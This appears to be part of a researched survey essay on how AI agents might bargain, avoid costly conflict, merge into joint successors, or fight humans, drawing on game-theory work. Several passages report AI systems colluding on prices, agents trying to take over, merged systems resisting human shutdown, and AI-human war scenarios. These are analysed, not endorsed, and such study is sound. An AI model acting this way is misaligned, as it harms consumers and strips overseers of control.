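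Two strategies that Glass designed to support cooperation treated each other as enemies. The first refuses to share with anyone who shares with exploiters. The second treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Someone who always shares also shares with exploiters, so the first strategy would refuse to share with them, and the second punishes it for that. This happened even though everyone in these games can see that mutual sharing or mutual cooperation is the good outcome. None of these experiments tests whether models can use readable strategies to choose among several good agreements that they rank differently.

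### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky expected that competent agents, instead of racing to commit, would find a policy between accepting every offer and holding to a fixed minimum. Under this policy, the responder rejects unfair offers just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

Suppose a proposer divides 10, and the responder thinks 5 each is fair. If the proposer proposes to keep 8, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/8, so the proposer gets just under 5 on average. In general, if the responder thinks the proposer's fair share is *f* and the proposer proposes to keep *x*, the responder accepts with probability just under *f*/*x*.

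| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

Proposers who care only about money and know the policy will offer an even split. The policy matters more when proposers sincerely disagree about what is fair. In the earlier example, the proposer thought 25 out of 100 was a decent offer, and the responder's minimum was 40. Under Yudkowsky's policy, the responder accepts the 25 almost 80 per cent of the time, because the proposer would keep 75, and the 60 left after the responder's minimum is 80 per cent of that. On average the proposer gets 60 and the responder gets 20. In the case with a risk-averse B, A might ask for its Nash share of 66.7 while B thinks A deserves its Kalai–Smorodinsky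 share of 61.8. The deal then fails about 7 per cent of the time instead of always. The loss grows with the disagreement, but some of the surplus always remains.

A responder might use the policy to back a greedy idea of fairness, such as that the proposer deserves only 1. The proposer can use the same policy. If the responder insists on 9, the proposer gives in with a probability just under 5/9, so the responder gets just under 5 on average.

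The policy needs commitment, because once an offer of 2 has arrived, the responder does better by accepting it than by rejecting it 37.5 per cent of the time. The proposer must also know about the policy in advance. It cannot infer the probability of rejection from a single refusal, so it needs either the responder's code or a long record of the responder's past decisions. The incentive is also weak, because a proposer who tries to keep 8 loses almost nothing on average, and a small error or a bit of pride could tip the decision. Rejecting more often would deter such offers more strongly but waste more when the disagreement is sincere.

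The responder must also know how much the proposer stands to gain, so the policy does not solve the problem of private information. Suppose an item is worth 80 to the buyer and the seller asks 70. If the seller's cost is 60, each side gains 10, and the buyer should accept. If the cost is 20, the seller gains 50 when 30 would be fair, so the buyer should accept less than 60 per cent of the time. A seller with a cost of 20 will therefore claim a cost of 60, and the buyer needs some way to check the claim.

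### Making failure less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties may still make incompatible demands, but those demands do less damage. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a trusted expert. If both countries send troops to demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

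| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3 each (war) | Aliceland 2, Bobbesia 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | Aliceland 0, Bobbesia 2 | 1 each |

The countries could also send only their leaders to make the demand, without raising armies. If both did that, a clash would be harmless and worth 1 to each. But a country with an army can invade one without, so by default both raise armies. To improve on this, each parliament gives its expert new instructions to raise no army but to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war, worth −3. These instructions apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones.

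The experts now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should play it the same way. A country that would have won the desert still wins it, and whenever there would have been a war, two leaders clash harmlessly instead. The parliaments don't have to agree on a fair division or predict what the experts will do, though a prediction would let them calculate the benefit. For example, in the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each expert makes the demand a quarter of the time, so under the old instructions there is a war one time in 16. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

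Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the experts never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that the experts play games with the same structure in the same way. Their 2025 paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, uses similar assumptions to help someone who can choose which game others will play but cannot tell which equilibrium they will reach.

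#### Surrogate goals

The same idea can protect an agent from threats. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the plans of the research institute Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni describes an agent that builds a successor with an extra, surrogate goal.

In the earlier example, a threatener demanded 10 and would otherwise do 40 of damage. The target's owner could make the agent care about a worthless file as much as it cares about avoiding that damage. If the threatener loses slightly less by deleting the file than by doing the damage, it will prefer to threaten the file. The agent gives in exactly as often as before, so the threatener loses no bargaining power. But if the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the owner loses a worthless file instead of 40. In the case where the two sides had different priors, this would have removed the target's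 entire loss.

Unless the threatener is sure that the agent will give in to threats against the file as readily as to threats of real damage, it will threaten real damage. It therefore needs to see in detail how the agent makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, consider this transparency unattainable when the decisions are made in the minds of people with a stake in the outcome.

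#### Promises that others can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for improvements that need only promises whose violation others can see. In their example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can claim it with its navy or a diplomatic announcement. The countries first promise to carry out a particular result, sometimes a lottery, for each pair of choices. They then write their choices on paper and reveal them at the same moment.

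| Choices | If they act directly | If they write choices on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| One sends its navy, one announces | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 each | −4 each |

These better results are possible because an agreement gives the countries an option that neither would use alone. One country can claim the whole seaway with its navy while the other responds with only an announcement, which is worth 8 to the first and −1 to the second. Normally, a country that claimed more than the disputed part would face international outrage. A two-thirds chance of this result and a one-third chance of the reverse is worth an average of 5 to the first country and 2 to the second.

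Every payoff in the new game is 0.6 times the old payoff plus 2, so the countries have the same incentives as before and both do at least as well. When both choose the navy, they now fight half of the time instead of every time. Courts or reputation could enforce the promise because anyone can see whether a country has kept it. The countries can also make their own decisions instead of relying on experts.

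A promise not to do something can be enough. In another example, Alice is a contract lawyer who can hide loopholes in the fine print, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which is less useful to both. If Alice credibly promises to include no loopholes, Bob has no reason to insist. Each ends up one point better off than without the promise, whatever demands they would have made.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has such an improvement based on promises not to take certain actions, so no known method is fast for every large game. But they found a fast method for games like the one with choices on paper.

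#### Programs that renegotiate

Another version combines safe Pareto improvements with readable programs. DiGiovanni describes two AI agents negotiating over which values to give a successor system. A demands half the say. B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They could submit renegotiation programs, which make the same demands but fall back on a less destructive result if the demands clash. Here, both agents would try to take over, but without the device. If only one side submits a renegotiation program, that program acts as its owner originally planned.

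The parties could also agree to simulate a conflict and honour the result. This could help parties with different beliefs, such as the two optimists who each expected 0.6 from a costly contest over a prize worth 1. If they trust the same simulation, each expects 0.7 from it because it avoids the contest's cost of 0.1. Both therefore prefer it to the real contest. But the loser must be bound to accept the result, or the simulation has the same weakness as Powell's coin toss. The simulation must also be accurate, which may require secret information about both sides' strength.

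The parties still have to choose the fallback. A might accept only a lottery that reflects its chances in a war, while B insists on an even one. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by having each party's program propose a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. A rule then picks an efficient outcome from those in both sets. The parties have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because each can get the same results under any rule by adjusting its set.

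In the meeting example, person 1 can safely accept any fallback that gives person 2 no more than 1. Person 2 would get 1 by giving in and meeting in slot 1, so such a fallback does not reward holding out. Person 2 can make the same offer to person 1. Both sets then include slot 3, which gives each of them 1, so they meet in that slot instead of not meeting. If person 2 is also willing to accept slot 1, person 1 can still get 3.

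This leads to a general guarantee that each party gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome it likes least. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the guarantee rules out annihilation. They note that Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal for agents with different ideas of fairness offers the same guarantee if everyone follows it, but that he did not prove that each agent would want to follow it.

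The value of the guarantee depends on the problem. When two parties divide 100 units, one efficient outcome gives A everything and another gives B everything, so the guarantee is zero for both, the same as they would get if they failed to agree. The guarantee helps when conflict would leave the parties worse off than surrender, as with wars and threats. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that parties with certain beliefs will not agree to anything better than the guaranteed minimum.

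The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The parties can read each other's programs exactly and know that the programs will run as written.
- They choose their programs independently, so neither expects to influence the other by committing first.
- Each knows what every outcome is worth to both. Macé and colleagues expect that conditional disclosure could extend the result to private information.
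- Each is certain that the other will not bargain harder because of its willingness to accept a fallback.
- A party that expects to do equally well either way chooses the program with more chances to settle.

The fourth assumption, about beliefs, is the easiest to doubt. The argument for it is that B gains nothing by bargaining harder if A withdraws the fallback in response. But DiGiovanni notes that B might not look closely at A's program and might bargain harder against anyone who uses fallbacks. The published program also offers its fallback even if B bargains harder, which leaves A open to exploitation, and DiGiovanni says it needs reworking.

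#### The temptation to demand more

Parties may demand more if they know that a clash will do less harm. Suppose A and B must again each lock in a demand of 60 or 40 out of 100. When a clash left them with nothing, locking in 60 made sense only if the chance that the other would do the same was below one third. If they have agreed on a fallback that gives each of them 30 after a clash, it makes sense whenever that chance is below two thirds. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each now locks in 60 two thirds of the time and still gets 40 on average, so the higher demands cancel the entire benefit of the fallback. Against a party that has not agreed to the fallback, the higher demands cause more breakdowns.

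For this reason, each side will want to know that the other's demands do not depend on the fallback. DiGiovanni distinguishes two forms of this condition. Under participation independence, a party demands the same amount as it would if the other side had refused the fallback. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands the same amount as it would if it had known from the beginning that the other side would refuse. A party that always demands 60, but would have demanded 50 if it had not counted on a fallback, meets the first condition but not the second. DiGiovanni considers it an open question which one the other side would require.

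In the desert story, the parliaments have a reason to demand more because they know that a clash will be harmless, while the experts have none because their instructions tell them to treat a clash between the leaders as a war. Oesterheld raises a similar concern about surrogate goals, which is that owners who expect their AI systems to have this protection in twenty years may make riskier decisions in the meantime.

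Oesterheld also points to a gap in the case for using these methods. An improvement on the default makes both sides better off, but one side might do better still with a third option. For example, if Aliceland expects Bobbesia to back down, it could order its expert to send troops whatever happens. DiGiovanni and colleagues respond by requiring that their programs improve on any strategies the parties might have chosen, not only on one default.

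#### Commitments that rule the method out

An agent can also make a safe Pareto improvement impossible before anyone has proposed one. If it locks in a threat without an exception for fallbacks, its successors cannot add the exception later. DiGiovanni thinks that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, it may set its demands as if threats against the surrogate goal were harmless, because it does not yet care about that goal. The pressure to commit early, which drives commitment races, makes both mistakes more likely.

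Well-meant safety rules could have the same effect. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could not adopt a surrogate goal to protect itself from threats. The developers could avoid this by allowing surrogate goals when the system cannot reach a human.

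## Would superintelligent agents settle by default?

Some methods for securing agreement may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. Developers could build these methods into their systems or let the systems decide whether to adopt them. Letting the systems decide makes sense if superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems far more capable than people in nearly every field, will find their own way to avoid conflicts that none of them want.

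### Agreeing on how to agree

Torges doubts that superintelligent agents would settle by default, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, and each would probably have preferred complete surrender to it, yet they came close to fighting one. A superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would not have wanted to avoid war any more than the real ones did. They would also have had to choose among the same acceptable settlements, which the two sides ranked differently.

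Torges illustrates this with a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Suppose hearing Stravinsky together is worth 5 to one friend and 1 to the other, hearing Bach together is worth 2 and 3, and going alone is worth nothing. Stravinsky gives the larger total and Bach the more equal split. If one friend chooses the concert with the larger total and the other chooses the one with the more equal split, they go to different concerts and both get nothing.

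If the two friends tried to agree on a standard first, they would be bargaining over the same thing again, because the largest total favours the first friend and equality favours the second. A rule for choosing between standards would favour one of them too. The same happens when two agents try to agree on a common prior. Torges calls these "incompatibility problems all the way down", and concludes that developers cannot safely leave them to more capable successors. Training may also fix a system's prior, or its idea of an acceptable deal, before the system can reflect on either.

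The regress means agreement is not guaranteed, but it does not make agreement unlikely. People face the same regress and usually stop it by tossing a coin or meeting in the middle. Two friends who prefer different concerts but can phone each other would settle on one quickly, since each would rather hear the wrong composer than go alone. When Liang and Xu gave flagship models from different companies ten rounds to talk, every pair reached a deal. Torges replies that irrevocable commitments or very destructive weapons may leave no time for a second attempt.

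Torges also considers whether advanced agents will be reasonable enough to look together for a rule both can accept. This may well happen, but current training methods don't ensure it.

### Six causes of costly conflict

Torges's argument concerns agents that choose incompatible agreements. In their 2022 series of posts, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni look for every way agents that maximise expected utility can reach one outcome when they would all prefer another. They find six causes and argue informally that there are no others.

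| Cause | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that a party can't or won't disclose | A makes a low offer because B is probably weak | proof of B's strength |
| Inability to commit | B attacks before A grows stronger | a promise that A cannot break |
| An indivisible prize and no way to draw lots | two princes claim one throne | a binding lottery |
| An inefficient equilibrium | both partners play safe although a joint project pays more | a reason to expect the other to switch |
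| Miscoordination | both parties lock in 60 of 100 units | matching expectations, or a way out of the commitments |
| Fear of agents that punish cooperation | A refuses every deal because it thinks B attacks agents that cooperate | evidence that B does not |

The argument that the list of six causes is complete starts with agents that hide nothing, can make conditional commitments and can draw lots. By the folk theorem for conditional commitments, these agents always have an efficient equilibrium. So if a game has no efficient equilibrium, the agents must fail at least one of those three conditions, which gives the first three causes. If an efficient equilibrium exists and the agents still do badly, they are either in a worse equilibrium or not in equilibrium at all, which gives the other three. Clifton and colleagues consider the fourth and sixth causes unlikely.

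Agents may also fight because they don't mind fighting. A spiteful agent values harm to its rival, and an unforgiving one would rather punish forever than accept less than it wanted. Such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder forms also narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to conflict. Developers could create these preferences by accident. If training rewards an agent for outscoring its opponents, the agent gains from lowering their scores as well as raising its own.

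### Could they inspect each other?

The argument for optimism is that superintelligent agents could remove the causes in the table by means that people lack. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that such agents would probably learn to specify and check an AI system's values precisely, even if the agents themselves started out as huge arrays of numbers that nobody could read. Agents with this ability could prove their private information to each other and show that they will keep their promises, which would remove the first three causes, including both of Fearon's main explanations for war.

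Clifton and colleagues take this seriously but give three reasons why it may come too late or cost too much:

- Agents that are opaque to each other may need time and resources to build more transparent successors. An agent that spends them could fall fatally behind a rival that does not.
- AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves or examine each other's inner workings. During that period, they might handle information and commitment no better than people do.
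- Some facts may be too complex to disclose. The only way to find out how willing a vast civilisation is to fight might be to run expensive simulations of it, and the other side would still have to check that the simulated civilisation was the real one.

The first two reasons apply only until agents are mature and transparent, so they bear on whether the agents will get through the early period without a disaster. The third could be permanent, but bargainers seldom need to know everything. In Fearon's model of war, A needs to learn only whether B is tough or weak, and it could learn that from a rough estimate of B's costs.

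Today's AI systems are far from being able to inspect each other. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AI systems reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise treats disclosing source code or utility functions as suitable only for simpler software agents. It suggests that agents based on language models could instead make commitments to each other in terms of values and justify their proposals to everyone involved. But it leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to hold a principle, so the original problem of private information remains.

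### Merging instead of bargaining

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AI systems to companies that want to cooperate. Companies can trade, which involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing deals because of hidden information. They can also merge, which avoids some of these problems but creates others, because managers and staff pursue their own interests. Two AI systems could merge by creating a third that pursues the goals of both. Dai thought this might be much more attractive for them than for companies, because the new system, unlike a company's staff, would have no interests of its own.

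*Values handshakes* describes such a merger as an alternative to war. If both sides can predict who would win, fighting is pointless, and they can build a successor that weights each side's values in proportion to its strength. A side with a 60 per cent chance of victory would get 60 per cent of the weight.

Handing everything to a joint successor would solve the commitment problem that drove B to attack in Fearon's model. A and B share a stream worth 1,000, and A, which is growing stronger, has a 40 per cent chance of winning an immediate war. After the costs of fighting, A expects 300 from that war and B expects 500. Both would therefore do better under a joint successor that gave A between 300 and 500 and B the rest. A's growing strength would no longer matter, because A would control nothing it could use against B.

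The two must still choose a division within that range. Weighting the two in proportion to their present strength would give A 400, which is the middle of the range and a natural focal point. A might argue for 500 because it is about to grow stronger. If both lock in their demands before they talk, they can clash over the surplus of 200 just as they would have over a price. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength before the merger, so the successor removes private information only from later disputes.

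Weighting the two sides' goals 60 to 40 does not always divide the resources 60 to 40. If both sides value every unit equally, however many they already have, and the successor maximises the weighted sum of their goals, it will give every unit to the side with the larger weight, because each unit adds more to the sum when that side gets it. The parties would have to specify the shares themselves, or draw lots with odds of 60 to 40.

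#### Building the successor

*A Common-Sense Case* concedes that creating a joint successor may not be trivial, since each party could try to sabotage it in its own favour. It argues that people sometimes manage comparable projects, such as international treaties, and that superintelligent agents would surely manage too, perhaps with cryptographic guarantees. But a flawed successor may be harder to correct than a treaty, which can include provisions for changing it later, because the successor may already control everything.

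*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* raises the more basic objection that AI systems may have no explicit utility functions to combine, just as people don't. That would make merging harder but not impossible, because a successor could instead enforce a negotiated division of resources.

In the scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, Steven Veld imagines a settlement between three rival AI systems. Two pursue their own goals, and the third represents the United States and its allies. They divide outer space 50, 25 and 25 per cent and design a fourth system to enforce the deal. The first two get more than their strength would justify because the third is averse to risk and conflict, as in the bargaining solutions that penalise risk-averse parties.

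In Veld's story, the enforcer has to run on new chips that take nearly a year to manufacture. For the first few months, until inspectors have better ways to check what data centres are doing, the parties can verify the deal only by shutting down roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Even at the end, the systems are not entirely sure that the enforcer has the goals they meant to give it. The story makes it plausible that a deal could remain fragile for a year after everyone had accepted its terms, though it is not evidence that events would go this way.

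Merging could also conflict with human control. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai points out that a system that lets people shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that does not. If merging gives systems an advantage, developers will be under pressure to give up that control.

### Would they find good bargaining methods themselves?

A superintelligent agent would have strong reasons to learn to bargain well, since bargaining badly would lose it resources. On this view, bargaining skill is part of general ability, and people have nothing to teach a superintelligence about the mathematics of bargaining.

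Greater capability should prevent breakdowns that come from mistakes. In Liang and Xu's study, for example, the flagship models never signed a loss-making contract, while the weak models did. A more capable agent should also be less prone to the self-serving bias that made students reject reasonable settlements. But bargaining skill includes the ability to get a larger share. When Erdogan and colleagues gave some of the most capable models full information in an auction, the models demanded more and lost deals they had made with less information.

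Both sides gain if they adopt compatible bargaining methods, but each gains most if the method favours its own side. An agent can therefore work hard to improve its bargaining without moving closer to the method its counterpart has chosen.

Agents might choose the same method if good reasoning always leads to the same conclusion. *A Common-Sense Case* argues that bad reasoners err in many different ways while good ones grow more alike, so superintelligent agents could predict each other's decisions by examining their own. If so, miscoordination would disappear. Two copies of one program can predict each other this way, since both use the same rule to pick a concert.

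Agents from different developers have less reason to expect convergence, because good reasoning alone does not determine their priors or what they expect of each other. Affonso's results also count against convergence, since how readily a model cooperated was more closely related to its developer than to its ability. Future systems could still converge, but developers cannot assume they will.

### Systems that learn alone

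Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, trace the problem to how developers build AI. Developers train models on a fixed body of text, tune them against a fixed measure of reward and test them on fixed benchmarks, none of which reacts to what the model does. Trivedi and colleagues call this approach solipsistic because it treats the rest of the world as unresponsive, although people, institutions and other AI systems react once a system is in use.

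In one example, three competing AI booking services learn to make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while fully booked restaurants have empty tables, even though each system has done its own task perfectly. The harder a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, which destroys the pattern.

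Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable system might fail to predict these reactions, because a new system creates situations with no precedent to learn from and other agents respond to the predictions themselves. Each agent can model the other's model of it, but this has to stop at some level, where the agent again treats the other as fixed. Trivedi and colleagues compare this with financial markets, where decades of better models have not produced reliable long-range forecasts because traders act on whatever the models predict.

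The comparison with traders fits some parts of bargaining better than others. Like traders, bargainers hiding their reservation prices profit by being unpredictable. But bargainers who want a deal also gain by being predictable about which settlement they will accept, and they can tell each other which one that is.

Some of the paper's own evidence suggests that AI systems can settle without much help. It cites experiments in which language models setting prices for competing firms kept those prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Trivedi and colleagues count this as a failure because customers pay more, but for the sellers it is a successful agreement. Their argument is therefore stronger as a warning about how such systems could harm others than as a prediction that the systems will fail to agree.

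The argument also concerns a training method, which could change. The proposal is to test systems against partners that adapt and to treat institutions, such as rules for bidding or reputation, as part of the design. Such tests are hard to standardise because the score depends on which partners the evaluators choose and how those partners learn.

### When the other side is human

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory to a conflict between people and AI systems with roughly human-level power and conflicting goals. Goldstein sets aside systems far stronger than people, because the stronger side would lose so little by fighting that it would have no reason to bargain.

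The first danger is disagreement about who would win. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, no settlement satisfies both sides once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 per cent. Goldstein thinks this disagreement is likely because nobody has fought such a war before, benchmark scores are weak evidence of military strength, and AI systems may analyse the evidence differently from people. Many people may also underestimate AI systems so badly that they don't try to bargain at all.

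The second danger is that AI systems could grow stronger quickly and unpredictably, for example by improving themselves. A treaty might not help, because some of its terms would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the systems, while people would become weaker if they allowed the systems to improve themselves.

The third danger is that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies have often refrained from attacking cities or using poison gas, partly because each side had cities and soldiers to protect. AI systems may have no civilians or territory of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities, so the usual focal points for restraint would be missing.

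Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and making the two sides more similar, perhaps by giving AI systems a territory. But a cap is itself a bargain that shifts power, the kind Goldstein considers hard to strike, and a territory could give the systems a base from which to grow stronger.

Two superintelligent agents would escape some of these difficulties, because they would think at similar speeds and each would have data centres to lose. They would be least able to escape the second danger, a shift in power, since either might suddenly improve itself. The 1914 fear of a rising Russia concerned a change over several years, while two such agents might have to worry about a change within weeks.

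### What developers could do

Torges thinks that developers are better placed than their systems to prevent conflict, because the developers know less. Suppose two companies can train their systems on either of two standards for dividing gains. One standard will give the first company's system 60 per cent of the gains and the other will give it 40, but nobody yet knows which. Each company expects 50 per cent either way, so neither has a reason to prefer one standard, and they can choose by tossing a coin. Once the systems can work out which standard favours them, each has a reason to push for a different one.

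The companies could therefore agree on compatible training choices, such as similar reward structures, shared instructions for high-stakes negotiations, or tournaments in which their systems meet before release. A company would have little reason to break such an agreement, because doing so would make its own system incompatible with the others. However, the same training procedure can produce incompatible systems if it starts from different random numbers. Companies in a close race may also make their choices before they see each other's. A rule that every new system must work with existing ones would avoid this, but it would reward whoever released a system first, which might speed up the race.

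Torges prefers that the developers build one system together. The companies would then not have separate AI agents bargaining for them, and none could easily withdraw. But they would have to negotiate what the system should value and who should own it, and antitrust law might forbid the merger. Torges also knows of no case in which organisations merged solely to solve a coordination problem. Countries built the International Space Station and the physics laboratory CERN together mainly to share costs or expertise. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that a single system is a single point of failure, with no rival system to notice if its goals are subtly wrong.

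Being careful about early commitments would help whether developers build one system or several. Clifton and colleagues suggest a manual for the people who oversee AI systems, describing which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. The manual would only need to keep early systems from locking in a disastrous policy before they were wise enough to choose a good one, which doesn't require solving bargaining theory. But a cautious system may lose to a rival that commits first, so each developer has a reason to wait for the others to adopt the manual.

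The remaining proposal is to make commitments easier to verify. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) recommends connecting agents to existing tools such as legal contracts and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed to. That could prevent broken contracts like those in the catering experiment. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitment is "dual-use", because an agent that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to a threat, and it may be unable to back out if circumstances change.

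Clifton and colleagues add that a partial improvement could be worse than none. Suppose again that a threatener demands 10 and will otherwise do 40 of damage, losing 20 itself. It can prove some of its commitments to the target but not others. Bluffs are common, so the target pays only if it sees proof.

| Chance that the threatener can prove its commitment | Threatener's average gain from committing | Result | Average destruction |
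|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | it makes no commitment | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | it commits and carries out a fifth of its threats | 12 |
| 100% | 10 | it commits and the target always pays | 0 |

As verification improves, a harmless situation first becomes destructive and then peaceful again, and even with perfect verification the target pays 10 each time.
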